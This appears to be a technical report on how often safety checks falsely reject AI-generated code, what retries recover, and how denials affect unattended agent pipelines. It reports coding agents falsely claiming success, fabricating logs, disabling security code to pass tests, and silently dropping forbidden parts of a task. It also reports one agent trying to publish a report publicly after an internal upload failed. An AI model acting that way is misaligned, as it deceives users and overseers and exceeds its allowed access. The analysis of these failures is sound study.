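A check may reject a program for writing files that the user asked for. The check has correctly detected a file write, and its designers intended to block file writes, so the policy conflicts with the task. More accurate analysis would not prevent the rejection, because the program does write to a file.

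The operator can change the policy for tasks that need it. *MuninAI* delivers its results as a script, a data file and a figure, so a blanket ban on file writes would make little sense there. *MoMHa* already adjusts its list to the type of task, and an operator could do the same for file writes.

Developers can also keep the ban and let another part of the system save the files. The generated program could print each line with its date, and the application running it could then write the lines to separate files in a folder the user has chosen. This takes more work to build, and the developers have to anticipate which kinds of output people will want.

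If the operator won't do either, the system should tell the user that it can't create files. Otherwise the model can pass the check only by writing a program that leaves out what the user asked for.

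## How often are legitimate programs rejected?

Published rejection rates range from zero to 23%, but most of them measure how often a check rejects programs of any kind, not just legitimate ones. Calculating a false rejection rate requires knowing which rejected programs were harmless, and of the studies below, only the test of STELP and CodeShield began with programs known to be safe.

The most detailed figures come from Sieve, the system that turns questions about security logs into scripts.

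### Sieve's benchmark

Luo and colleagues wrote 133 questions about five logs totaling 659,045 lines. The logs cover remote logins (SSH), scheduled jobs (cron), network address assignment (DHCP), security events on Linux machines (Audit), and Puppet, a tool that keeps computers' settings consistent. Eighty of the questions are simple and ask for certain lines or a field from those lines, such as the ports on which an SSH server listens. The other 53 are complex and require a script to count or connect events, for example to find users who logged in from two different addresses within 60 seconds.

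For each question, the researchers compared the rows that a script returned with the correct rows. Precision (P) is the share of returned rows that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of correct rows that the script returned. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with no correct rows scores 0. One hand-written search in the study found 42,000 of the 152,000 correct lines, a recall of 0.28, and scored 0.43.

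Sieve averaged 0.939 in its cheapest practical setup, with 0.973 on simple questions and 0.905 on complex ones. Scripts like those an analyst might write in a few minutes did about as well on most of the simple questions but averaged 0.66 on the complex ones.

Sieve got those scores with its safety check on. Its prompt also forbids file writes, so a model that followed instructions would have had little reason to break most of the check's rules.

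### What rejections cost in accuracy

Retries normally hide most of the effect of a rejection. When Luo and colleagues switched them off, which produced the 23% rejection rate, the average score fell from 0.947 to 0.724. (The starting point is slightly above 0.939 because this experiment gave the model more elaborate descriptions of the log formats.)

| Log | Simple, with retries | Simple, without | Complex, with retries | Complex, without |
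|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.984 | 0.574 | 0.954 | 0.479 |
| SSH | 0.971 | 0.903 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| Cron | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.741 |
| Puppet | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.490 |
| DHCP | 0.945 | 0.813 | 0.861 | 0.617 |

Rejections seem to account for almost the whole drop. If 23% of queries score zero and the rest average 0.947, the overall average should be 0.77 × 0.947, or 0.729, close to the measured 0.724. For the complex Audit questions, where the check rejected half of the scripts, the same calculation gives 0.477 (half of 0.954), and the measured score was 0.479. Retries can also fix crashes and badly formatted output, but those problems apparently lowered the score only slightly.

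Complex questions lost 0.32 on average, compared with 0.12 for simple ones. A complex question usually needs a longer script, which contains more code that could trigger a check. Script length can't be the full explanation, though, because the simple Audit questions lost 0.41 while the simple cron and Puppet questions had no rejections. The paper doesn't explain why the logs differ so much.

Some of the difference may be due to chance. There are only eight complex Audit questions, so a 50% rejection rate means four rejected scripts, and its 95% confidence interval is 16% to 84%. None of the scripts for the twelve simple cron questions were rejected, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

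The 23% average is more reliable, but it comes from a single run. When Luo and colleagues repeated other parts of the experiment five times, about 5% of queries got a perfect score in some runs and zero in others. They didn't repeat the version without retries, so the paper doesn't show how much the rejection rate varies between runs.

### Were the rejected scripts harmless?

The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected scripts were harmful, and the false rejection rate depends heavily on that number. Suppose the check rejected 31 of the 133 scripts, or about 23%. If all 133 were acceptable, the false rejection rate was also 23%. If ten of the 31 were harmful, the check falsely rejected 21 of 123 acceptable scripts, or 17%. If all 31 were harmful, the false rejection rate was zero. The overall rejection rate is therefore an upper limit on the false rejection rate, as long as the check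 doesn't let many harmful scripts through.

Most of the rejected scripts were probably harmless. There was no evident reason for the model to produce dangerous code, and a script that saved its results in its working directory, where the sandbox permits writing, would have broken the rule without damaging anything.

Some of the rejected programs may have been useless, though. If a script wrote its results to a file and printed nothing, the analyst would have received an empty answer, so blocking it wouldn't count as a false rejection.

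The 23% figure is for scripts written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Luo and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and kept the same prompt, the check rejected no scripts in 133 queries, once the connection to OpenAI's service was working. The difference is a clue to what triggered the rejections. It is too large to be due to chance, since zero rejections in 133 queries puts the true rate for GPT-5.4 below about 2.7%.

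The check therefore can't be rejecting anything that log scripts commonly need, or it would have rejected some of GPT-5.4's scripts too. Gemini's scripts must have regularly done something that GPT-5.4's did not. They might have saved results to a file despite the instructions, or done something harmless that looks like a file write, such as printing with `sys.stdout.write`. Reading the rejected scripts would show what it was.

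It is also a little surprising that Gemini was the model with the problem, because the researchers had used Gemini to tune the prompt on a small set of DHCP questions. They didn't change the prompt afterward.

A low rejection rate doesn't mean a model writes better scripts. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.838, well below Gemini's 0.947, and all of its zero scores came from scripts that ran without errors and returned the wrong rows.

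### Python and Bash

The 23% figure is for Python, and Luo and colleagues give no rejection rate for Bash. Sieve's Bash check might make more false rejections than its Python check, because it scans for individual tokens instead of walking a syntax tree, and it bans redirection, which is a normal part of shell scripting.

They do compare the accuracy of Python and Bash with retries on. For simple questions, the scores differ by less than 0.02 on four of the five logs. For complex questions, Python averages 0.91 and Bash 0.74. The gap is widest on the DHCP log, where Bash scored zero on 10 of the 21 complex questions and Python on two.

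The researchers attribute this to questions that require a script to track state. To find slow DHCP replies, for instance, a script has to match each request with its reply and subtract the times, even if midnight falls between them. Python has convenient tools for this, while Bash scripts approximate them with text-processing commands, and the approximations break on unusual cases. Bash did as well as Python on DHCP questions that only needed counting or a comparison of lists.

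This explanation is more convincing than blaming the safety check. If the ban on redirection were causing most of the failures, it would probably have lowered scores on some of the simple questions too. The published scores still can't rule out that a few of the ten zeros came from scripts that failed the check on every attempt.

### STELP and CodeShield on 164 safe programs

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP and CodeShield on 164 safe programs, which are the original samples from HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex.

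These are easy cases for a check on file writes and subprocess calls. One program tests whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Another tests whether a list of deposits and withdrawals ever takes the balance below zero. Neither needs to open a file or start another program, whereas a Sieve script has to open a log to do anything useful. Shinde and colleagues describe the set as a low-complexity use of code generation.

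STELP stopped only about three of the 164 programs, and with so few, chance matters a lot. The simplest formula for a 95% interval takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

3/164 ± 1.96 × √(0.0183 × 0.9817 ÷ 164) = 1.8% ± 2.1%

The lower end is below zero, which is impossible, so this approximation isn't suitable for such a small count. An exact method asks which true rates would make the observed result very unlikely. Let *p* be the true rate, and assume that the programs are independent. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which three or fewer rejections would occur only 2.5% of the time:

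Σ (from k = 0 to 3) C(164, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁶⁴⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(164, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of 164. The solution is *p* = 5.3%. The lower limit is 0.4%, the rate at which three or more rejections would occur only 2.5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a false rejection rate between 1 in 260 and 1 in 19.

Even that interval is too optimistic, because it accounts only for chance, and STELP's configuration was built around these same programs. If one of them needed the `hashlib` module, for instance, `hashlib` would have gone on the allowlist. A new program might need `datetime`, which isn't on the list. The false rejection rate on new programs is probably higher than 1.9%, but the interval can't show by how much.

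STELP still rejected three safe programs after this tuning, which is odd, and the paper doesn't give a reason. The configuration also limits each program to 200 milliseconds, so some of the three may have exceeded that limit.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by configuring a system on one half of the data and testing it on the other half. Shinde and colleagues came close to doing so in a separate test of whether STELP produces correct output. They kept the 361 programs from a public Python collection that fitted STELP's configuration. They don't report the share that didn't fit, which would have been a much better guide to how often STELP rejects unfamiliar programs.

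CodeShield rejected 11 or 12 of the same programs, or about 7%, with an interval from roughly 3% to 12%. This overlaps with STELP's interval, so the evidence that CodeShield makes more false rejections is borderline. Comparing the two program by program would be a sharper test, but it would require a list of which programs each tool rejected. CodeShield's figure is more trustworthy in one respect, because the researchers didn't configure CodeShield to suit these programs. But its rules cover insecure coding practices such as weak hash functions, so some of its rejections may have had nothing to do with files or processes.

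### Systems that count every refusal

The remaining figures come from systems doing their ordinary work, where the researchers counted refusals without sorting them into right and wrong.

Wang and colleagues don't state how many programs they used to calculate DrugClaw's rejection rate of under 1%. They tested DrugClaw on 5,035 questions in each of two modes, so there were probably thousands, and chance is unlikely to have affected the rate much. The rate is probably low partly because each program is short and queries a single database, which leaves few opportunities to use anything forbidden. A company that used DrugClaw's four-module allowlist for general data analysis would almost certainly see many more rejections.

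*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyzes recordings of brain activity. A model writes Python code to prepare the data, apply neural networks already trained on similar recordings, and classify the results, for example to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The code runs in a container that restricts imports and built-in functions and stops any script after 300 seconds.

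Across 325 attempts, 25 scripts failed because of a problem with the code. Seventeen had ordinary bugs, such as references to the wrong variable, and the other eight tried to import a module the sandbox didn't permit. Those eight are 2.5% of the attempts (interval 1.1% to 4.8%).

Most of the eight were probably false rejections. The tasks were scientific analyses of public data, and the model had no obvious reason to import anything dangerous. Liu and colleagues don't name the modules, though, so this is an inference from the setting. The figure may miss some refusals, because if a script called a built-in function the sandbox had removed, Python would have reported an undefined name, which looks like an ordinary bug.

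The largest count comes from *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build financial models. Each agent received three years of a company's accounts and had to produce a short memo and a spreadsheet estimating the value of the company's shares. It could run shell commands and write files but had no network access. Twenty-four agents attempted 48 tasks each, making 23,186 tool calls across 1,152 runs. The sandbox refused 163 of those calls, or 0.7%.

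These denials were a small share of the errors. At least 2,009 calls returned an error, and more than half of those were ordinary Python failures.

The 0.7% can't measure the effect of banning file writes, because the agents had to write files to finish the job. The sandbox must have been enforcing other limits. Lu and colleagues' error breakdown doesn't separate refusals of legitimate commands from the rest.

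As in Sieve, the model that writes the code strongly affects how often a sandbox rejects it. For each agent, the researchers report a combined rate of sandbox refusals and calls left incomplete by the agent's output limit. That rate is zero for four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, which made 920 calls.

### Why these rates can't be ranked

The table puts the measurements together. The intervals use the exact method described above.

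| System | What the researchers counted | Refusals | Rate | 95% interval | Did they know the code was harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scripts for 133 queries, without retries | About 31 | 23% | 16% to 31% | No |
| Sieve with GPT-5.4 | Scripts for the same 133 queries | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.7% | No refusals to judge |
| STELP | 164 safe programs | About 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% to 5.3% | Yes |
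| CodeShield | The same 164 programs | 11 or 12 | 7% | 3% to 12% | Yes |
| DrugClaw | Generated programs, number not reported | Not reported | Under 1% | Not possible to calculate | No |
| NS-Copilot | 325 attempts to run a script | 8 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 4.8% | No |
| Financial-model agents | 23,186 tool calls | 163 | 0.7% | 0.6% to 0.8% | No |

The rates in the table have different units, which is one reason not to read it as a ranking with DrugClaw near the top and Sieve at the bottom. The financial agents' 0.7% is about a thirtieth of Sieve's 23%, but it is a rate per tool call, and an average run contained 20 calls. If refusals were independent, about 13% of runs would have included at least one. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that meets one refusal may well repeat the same mistake, which would concentrate refusals in fewer runs. Sieve needs only one script per question,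 so its 23% is already a rate per task.

This clustering also makes the last interval in the table too narrow. The formula treats the 23,186 calls as independent, but they come from 24 agents, and calls from the same agent tend to be similar. A different set of agents could easily produce a rate outside 0.6% to 0.8%.

The programs differ, as do the units. HumanEval's programs are small, self-contained functions that nobody wrote with STELP in mind. Sieve's scripts read large files, and a model wrote them from a prompt that mentioned some of the rules. NS-Copilot's programs need scientific libraries, so a restriction on imports is more likely to affect them. Running any of these checks on another system's programs would change its rejection rate, perhaps by a lot. For example, DrugClaw's check would reject all of Sieve's scripts because it doesn't allow `open`.

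The figures also cover different kinds of rejection. Sieve's covers rejections before a script runs. STELP's includes any safe program that failed to finish under supervision, whether because it used a forbidden function or exceeded a time limit. NS-Copilot's covers only rejections for forbidden imports.

The rate for a single check can vary with the model. Sieve's fell from 23% to zero when the researchers changed only the model. A developer who wants to know how often a check will reject legitimate programs therefore has to measure it with the model, prompt and tasks that the system will use.

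Such a measurement doesn't have to be expensive. The developer can collect the programs that the model writes for a sample of real requests, run the check on all of them, and read the ones it rejects. For Sieve, that would have meant reading about 31 short scripts. To estimate a false rejection rate of around 2% to within one percentage point, the sample needs roughly 750 acceptable programs:

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 753

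The developer should not have used any of those programs to choose the rules. If the developer adds a module to the allowlist after reading the rejected programs, they have to measure the new rate on a fresh sample.

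## What does a retry recover?

A retry gives the model another chance to write a program that the check accepts. It recovers the task only if some acceptable program can do the job and the model writes it. In the studies below, retries fixed from about a quarter to all of the failures.

### The same program gets the same verdict

Resending a program that a static check has rejected does nothing, because the check applies the same rules to the same text. A retry often works after a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection. It may also work if the program slightly exceeded a time limit and the machine is less busy the second time, or if the check relies on a language model, which may return a different result.

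*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an agent that turns English questions into SQL queries for a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. Before the model writes anything, a fixed rule tests whether the question is relevant. The question must contain a phrase from one list, such as "how many" or "list", and a word from another, such as "crime" or "year". The rule rejects "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because it contains no phrase from the first list.

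This rule filters for relevance, not safety, but it shows the effect of leaving the input unchanged. It rejected the same eight of 96 valid questions in all 20 runs, for 160 false rejections. The agent's retry loop starts after this rule, so the question never changes. The rule would have accepted "List the year with the most homicide offenses" if a user had typed that.

Later in the process, the agent tests each SQL query with `EXPLAIN`, which makes the database plan a query without running it. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and writes a new query, up to a total of three attempts. At first, 160 queries failed this test, and the model fixed every one. Of these, 146 came from runs with a one-sentence prompt, in which the model often left out the quotation marks needed around column names. The error message typically named the column that the database couldn't find,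 which pointed to the mistake.

"Fixed" only means that the new query ran. Rao and colleagues don't report how many of the 160 returned the right result.

### How many retries are worth making?

A simple model helps here. Let *f* be the share of legitimate queries that the check rejects at first. Let *s* be the share of those that no rewrite can satisfy, for example because the user asked for a file and the check forbids writing one. For the rest, let *a* be the chance that a rewrite passes. After *k* retries, the share of legitimate queries still failing is

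*f* [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)ᵏ]

While the first term in the brackets never shrinks, the second shrinks with every retry because a query counts toward it only if all *k* rewrites fail.

Suppose *f* is 2%, *s* is 0.25 and *a* is 0.8. Out of 1,000 legitimate queries, the check rejects 20. A retry can recover 15 of those, but not the other five.

| Retries allowed | Queries still failing, per 1,000 | Extra model calls, per 1,000 queries |
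|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 38.7 |

One retry reduces failures from 2% to 0.8%, and four reduce them to about 0.5%, which is the floor, *fs*. The operator can get below the floor only by changing the policy or finding another way to produce the answer.

The average number of extra calls per query is

*f* [*sk* + (1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ) ÷ *a*]

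In the example, the first retry takes 20 calls and recovers 12 queries. The next three retries take 19 calls and recover only about three more, and 15 of those calls are for the five queries that can't succeed.

Retries add an average of only 0.04 calls per query, but those extra calls fall on a few users. In Sieve, the log-search system, the model's part of a query takes a median of 63 seconds, and one prompt that Luo and colleagues reproduce is about 20,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each retry takes as long as a typical query, an analyst whose script fails all five attempts waits more than five minutes and gets no result.

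In the model, every recoverable query has the same chance of passing on every attempt, which is probably too optimistic. An average of 80% could also mean that four-fifths of the recoverable queries always pass on the first rewrite and the rest never pass. One retry would still leave 0.8% failing, and three more would not reduce that. To find out which is closer to the truth, a developer has to record how many queries pass on each attempt, not just how many pass in the end.

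### What the model learns from a rejection

Luo and colleagues write that Sieve's next attempt after a rejection usually complied, but they don't count how often. The scores give a lower limit. A query that fails every attempt scores zero, so Sieve's average of 0.947 with retries means that at most 5.3% of queries failed every attempt. Without retries, the check rejected 23% of queries. If it rejected about as many first attempts in both runs, retries recovered at least three-quarters of the rejections.

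The effect of retries is even clearer on the eight complex Audit questions, where the check had rejected half of the scripts. With retries, they averaged 0.954. A single zero would have capped the average at 0.875, so all eight produced a script that passed the check and returned at least some correct rows.

Luo and colleagues also observe, without giving figures, that retries helped most after a detailed traceback (Python's report of where an error occurred and what kind it was) and less after a generic rejection message. Since rejections account for nearly all of the total gain, they presumably mean the gain per failure. The difference makes sense because a generic message, unlike a traceback, doesn't show which part of a harmless program caused the trouble.

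Guessing is especially hard after a false rejection. Suppose a check mistakes the list operation `ports.remove(80)` for a file deletion. If the message says only that the script is unsafe, the model might drop the step that reads the log. If it says "line 4: call to `remove`", the model can write this instead:

```
ports = [p for p in ports if p != 80]
```

The new line does the same job (and drops any repeats of the number), and the check accepts it.

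Retries also give harmful programs more chances to pass. If a check wrongly accepts 2% of harmful programs, and a model under an attacker's influence gets five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A detailed rejection message could raise that chance further. The risk matters less when a sandbox limits what an accepted program can do, but it is a reason to log repeated rejections instead of treating each attempt separately.

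### STELP repairs code that was meant to be unsafe

STELP, Capital One's screening system, has the highest published repair rate for a safety check. When STELP stops a program, a second language model turns the error, the stack trace (the chain of calls that led to the error) and the rule the program broke into plain-English advice. The coding model then receives its program, the advice, and an instruction to make the code safe without changing its logic.

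Shinde and colleagues report repairing 90.2% of samples in under two retries, while 8% took more than ten. Only about 2% fell in between, so a third or fourth retry would have added little. If every retry had an independent 90% chance of success, almost no samples would have needed more than ten, so the 8% seem to be samples that retrying rarely fixes.

However, Shinde and colleagues made these programs unsafe on purpose, by having Llama 3.3 70B insert flaws such as endless loops into simple functions from HumanEval. The same model later did the repairs. Every program therefore had a safe version from the start, the original function, and STELP accepts 98% of those originals. The researchers blame the 8% of programs that were not recovered mainly on the limits of the coding model.

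A falsely rejected program has no inserted flaw to remove. The model has to find another way to do something legitimate, which may be trivial (replacing one harmless function with another) or impossible (saving a file without writing one). The 90.2% figure is therefore poor evidence about false rejections. The researchers also do not report how many repaired programs still gave correct answers, although HumanEval's tests could have measured this.

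### Only 28 of 114

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a much lower figure for its package-name checker. Coding models sometimes recommend Python packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name on PyPI, the public package index, and wait for someone to install it. The checker collects the packages a program imports or installs, looks each one up on PyPI, and uses a classifier to flag those that exist but look suspicious.

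Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, passed on the first try for 186 of 300 prompts. The other 114 got one retry, and 28 of them passed, or 24.6% (95% interval roughly 17% to 33%). The system then sent the remaining cases to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which succeeded on 14 of the 85 it attempted. In total, 228 of the 300 prompts ended with an accepted program.

The retry may have worked badly because of its design. It prompted the model again at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, and the paper doesn't mention telling the model which package had failed. The prompts were also difficult, since about 105 were adversarial and some asked for made-up packages by name. The model ran out of attempts on 73% of the most adversarial group of prompts and on none of the routine data-engineering prompts.

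We cannot separate *s* from *a* with a single retry. If every case was recoverable and each rewrite had a 24.6% chance of success, four retries would have rescued 68% of cases. If a rewrite always worked for about a quarter of cases and never worked for the rest, four retries would have rescued no more cases than the single retry did.

In some cases, a retry probably had no chance of succeeding because the checker was wrong. It flagged `pil` 36 times as a suspicious lookalike of Pillow, a popular image library, but programs have to import Pillow as `PIL`. It also flagged `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of established libraries. Together with `pil`, these names account for 54 of the checker's 179 flags. Some of the 54 may have been real mistakes, since `pip install pil` is the wrong command for installing Pillow. But if the program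 only imported the library, no retry could have helped, because the library has no other import name.

Based on the larger model's failures, Raj and Sahu instead recommend a fallback from another model family, because both models belong to the Llama family and often invented the same packages, such as `pdfgenius`. That seems reasonable for invented names, though they didn't test it. It wouldn't help with `PIL`, which a model from any family would import the same way.

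### When to stop, and what to do next

Systems differ in how many attempts they allow and in what happens when the attempts run out.

| System | Attempts | What changes between attempts | After the last failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | Five | The model gets the error message | The query has no answer |
| Rao and colleagues' SQL agent | Three | The model gets the error message | The agent asks the user to rephrase |
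| *MuninAI* | Three, or fewer if an error repeats | The model repairs the code | The loop halts |
| Package-name checker | Two per model | The temperature rises, then a larger model takes over | The user gets a warning not to install |
| DrugClaw | One | Nothing | The system runs the database's standard search |

The research framework in *MuninAI* stops retrying if the same error recurs, on the assumption that the model is stuck. Two errors count as the same if they have the same type and occur at the same place in the code. In the worked example, this rule could avoid 15 of the 39 extra calls, because the five hopeless queries would get one retry each instead of four. But three recoverable queries also fail their first rewrite. If all three repeat their original errors, the system will stop retrying them too, and the failure rate will rise from 0.5% to 0.8% of queries.

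The rule needs care when the error is a rejection, because a checker usually raises all its rejections from the same few lines of its own code. Two unrelated rejections could therefore look like a repeat. Comparing which safety rule was broken and which line of the generated program broke it would avoid this.

Asking the user to rephrase, as the SQL agent does, works if the wording caused the problem. If the request needs something the check forbids, rephrasing won't help, and a message that names the restriction would be better.

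DrugClaw, the drug-information system, falls back on the database's standard search instead of retrying when a program is rejected, crashes or times out. The fallback is quick and works even when no rewrite could pass. But Wang and colleagues note that the system logs the failure without showing it, so the user can't tell that the results lack the program's filtering. The effect is probably small, since rejections are rare and fewer than 0.5% of calls time out, but the paper doesn't measure how good the answers are after a fallback.

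DrugClaw also falls back on web search for questions its databases can't answer well. When it did, 62.5% of its citations matched the benchmark's reference evidence, compared with 87.6% otherwise. Those questions were harder to begin with, so the fallback may not have caused the difference, but a user would still want to know whether an answer relied on web search.

### Rewrites that lose part of the task

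Passing the check and doing the job are different things. Suppose a user asks for the number of failed logins from each address, saved to a file. The model's program ends like this:

```
with open("failures.csv", "w") as out:
    for ip, n in counts.items():
        out.write(f"{ip},{n}\n")
```

The check rejects it for writing a file, and the model replaces the ending:

```
for ip, n in counts.most_common(10):
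    print(ip, n)
```

The new program passes the safety check, but it produces no file and its output covers only ten addresses. The check can't detect these failures because it only tests for forbidden operations, and even a program that did nothing would pass most such checks.

The formula above has the same flaw, since *a* is the chance that a rewrite passes the check, not the chance that it does what the user asked. If one in ten accepted rewrites leaves something out, then 1.5 of the 15 recovered queries are failures. The error could be larger for the five hopeless queries. The formula counts them as failing, but a model can often get such a request past the check by leaving out the forbidden part. If all five pass this way, the system's records will show no remaining rejections, even though five people didn't receive what they asked for.

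Sieve's format check would catch a missing column but not missing rows. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their retry loop catches only surface errors, and *MuninAI* also warns that a script can run without errors and still use the wrong variable or formula.

Tests based on the original request would catch more. In the example above, a test could check that the file exists and has one row for each address. *MuninAI* never lets its repair loop use tests written by the same agent, because the agent would probably weaken them until they passed. The tests have to come from the specification or from a separate step.

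### Claims of success after a failure

Studies of coding agents suggest that models don't reliably tell the user when they have left something out. None of these studies specifically covers rejections by a safety check, but they include agents that couldn't finish their work for other reasons.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. In 86 of them, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In 53, it produced false evidence, such as a fake log. One agent broke a configuration file, then said it had undone the change and that no differences remained, but the change was still there. The paper also describes agents that got past failing tests by disabling security code, which is much like getting past a check by dropping part of the task. We can't tell from these counts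 how often agents behave this way, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

Mistakes that look honest are also common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in agents' reports and finds that 69.3% overstate what the work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". Each step had succeeded, but the changes were on a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the user didn't have the result.

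Reports of failure seem much more trustworthy than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. In all nine unsupported final reports, the builders claimed to have finished. In another 21 reports, they admitted failure or partial completion, and none of these reports conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but it suggests checking claims of success first.

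*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training may reward the appearance of completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion. On easy tasks the two coincide, but a harder task takes more effort to finish and no more effort to claim as finished. A rejection makes a task harder in this way, so it could plausibly make false claims more likely.

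By contrast, *Truthgate* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, never hid a failure in 36 runs on programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. This puts the true rate of hidden failures on this setup below about 8%. The model sometimes declared the task done after changing a test, but it said what it had changed. When the researchers put the tests off-limits and added the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it said "done" in four of 12 runs but still disclosed the problem. The study used small tasks and only one model, so larger agents may well behave differently on longer jobs.

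Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and a retry prompt could include a similar one, such as "If you can't do the whole task within these rules, say which part is missing." Rao and colleagues tell their model to reply `INVALID_REQUEST` if no read-only query can answer the question. The system can also record what it rejected and show that to the user with the answer. An analyst who reads "the first script tried to save a file, which isn't allowed here" knows to look for the missing file, even if the model's report doesn't mention it.

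## What do false rejections do to a pipeline that runs unattended?

A person watching an agent can respond to a mistaken refusal by approving the command, rewording the request or doing the step by hand. Nobody is there to do this for an overnight job. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work through the night and produce finished code by morning. If a check wrongly stops one of them at 2 a.m., it may be hours before anyone notices.

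### Small rates over long runs

A long unattended job will probably hit at least one false denial. Anthropic measured a false denial rate of *p* = 0.4% for its own check. At that rate, the chance of at least one false denial in *n* harmless actions, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 55% for *n* = 200 and 98% for *n* = 1,000.

Whether that matters depends on what the pipeline does next. The agent may simply try another way, or the pipeline may skip one item and move on. At worst the whole run ends and has to start again from the beginning. In that case, the average number of actions it takes to get through a run is

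((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ *p*

because each denial throws away all the work before it. The table uses *p* = 0.4% and assumes that each action handles one item.

| What a false denial costs | Run of 200 actions | Run of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One retry | 201 actions in total | 1,004 actions in total |
| One item | 0.8 items lost | 4 items lost |
| The whole run, which then restarts | 307 actions in total | About 13,500 actions in total |

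Restarting is inconvenient for the shorter run and unworkable for the longer one. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every action gets a new verdict after a restart, when many checks would return the same verdict again.

Saving progress avoids most of the loss from a false rejection. The research agent in *MuninAI* stores its plan as a list of sub-questions, each with its status and notes, so a run interrupted after 18 minutes can resume where it stopped. Dividing the work into independent pieces also helps. In NS-Copilot, the system for brain recordings, refusing a script eliminates one candidate analysis and the run continues. A rejection is more serious when later steps depend on the rejected code. If a check rejects the program that merges two tables, the pipeline also loses every analysis of the merged table.

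### When should an agent give up?

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works without asking for permission while a second model, the classifier, screens its actions. Auto mode launched on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). After a denial, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to bypass the block.

As Anthropic first described the design, the agent stopped and handed control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no user was attached, Claude Code ended the process.

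Claude Code can now deny a single call in several cases where it used to halt. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, when a non-interactive run reaches either limit, Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. Interactive sessions still pause and ask, so one left open overnight can sit idle until morning. A setting added on November 6 denies any call that would otherwise wait for an answer. Since September, prompts about dangerous deletions have also expired after two minutes, and Claude Code then denies the command and suggests rewriting it.

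Ending the run loses the remaining work, but the failure is obvious. If the agent continues, it may finish everything except the step the check refused, and its final report may omit the gap. Continuing also gives an agent that has gone wrong more chances to do damage. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt and prompted the user for a decision, which only works when someone is there to answer. Continuing is easier to justify when the sandbox limits what the agent can reach and the pipeline tests for each required output at the end.

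### Three denials in a row are rarely bad luck

At a rate of 0.4%, independent errors would almost never trigger the three-in-a-row limit. A run of 200 actions has 198 places where a streak of three could begin, so the chance of one is at most

198 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.0000127

or about 1 in 79,000. Reaching twenty denials by chance is even less likely in a run of that length. It becomes a realistic possibility only in very long sessions, because the total carries over for the whole session. With 5,000 actions, the expected number of false denials is twenty, and slightly more than half of such sessions would reach the limit.

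When a harmless run is denied three times in a row, the denials therefore almost certainly have a common cause. Most likely, the task needs an operation the check won't allow, and the agent keeps trying versions of it. Suppose a nightly job has to copy its results to the team's cloud storage. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it, so it blocks the upload. The agent tries two other commands for the same destination, and the classifier blocks those too. Under the original rule, the run would end there, and none of the finished results would be delivered. The same thing would probably happen the next night.

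Even a modest tendency for false denials to repeat makes streaks much more common. Suppose one false denial in ten blocks an operation the task requires, and the agent's next two attempts at it each have an 80% chance of being refused. Then 0.1 × 0.8², or 6.4%, of false denials lead to three in a row. If the errors were independent, each of the next two attempts would have a 0.4% chance of being refused, and the figure would be 0.004², or 0.0016%, which is 4,000 times smaller.

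Anthropic's documentation fits this explanation. It attributes repeated denials for one destination mostly to missing context and recommends adding the destination to the list of trusted infrastructure. But Anthropic's posts on auto mode don't report how many sessions reached a limit or how many of those denials were mistakes. Correct denials can also come in streaks, because an agent may keep trying a harmful action in different ways. To tell correct denials from mistaken ones, someone has to look at what the agent was trying to do.

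A software update can cause denials in many runs at once. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic changed some unattended Claude Code runs, such as those on third-party cloud providers, to start in auto mode if the operator hadn't chosen a mode. On October 16, it changed them back to manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has approved it in advance. A job that relied on the default could have worked for two weeks and then failed, even though its code and tasks hadn't changed. Operators can prevent this by setting the mode explicitly.

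### When the missing results have something in common

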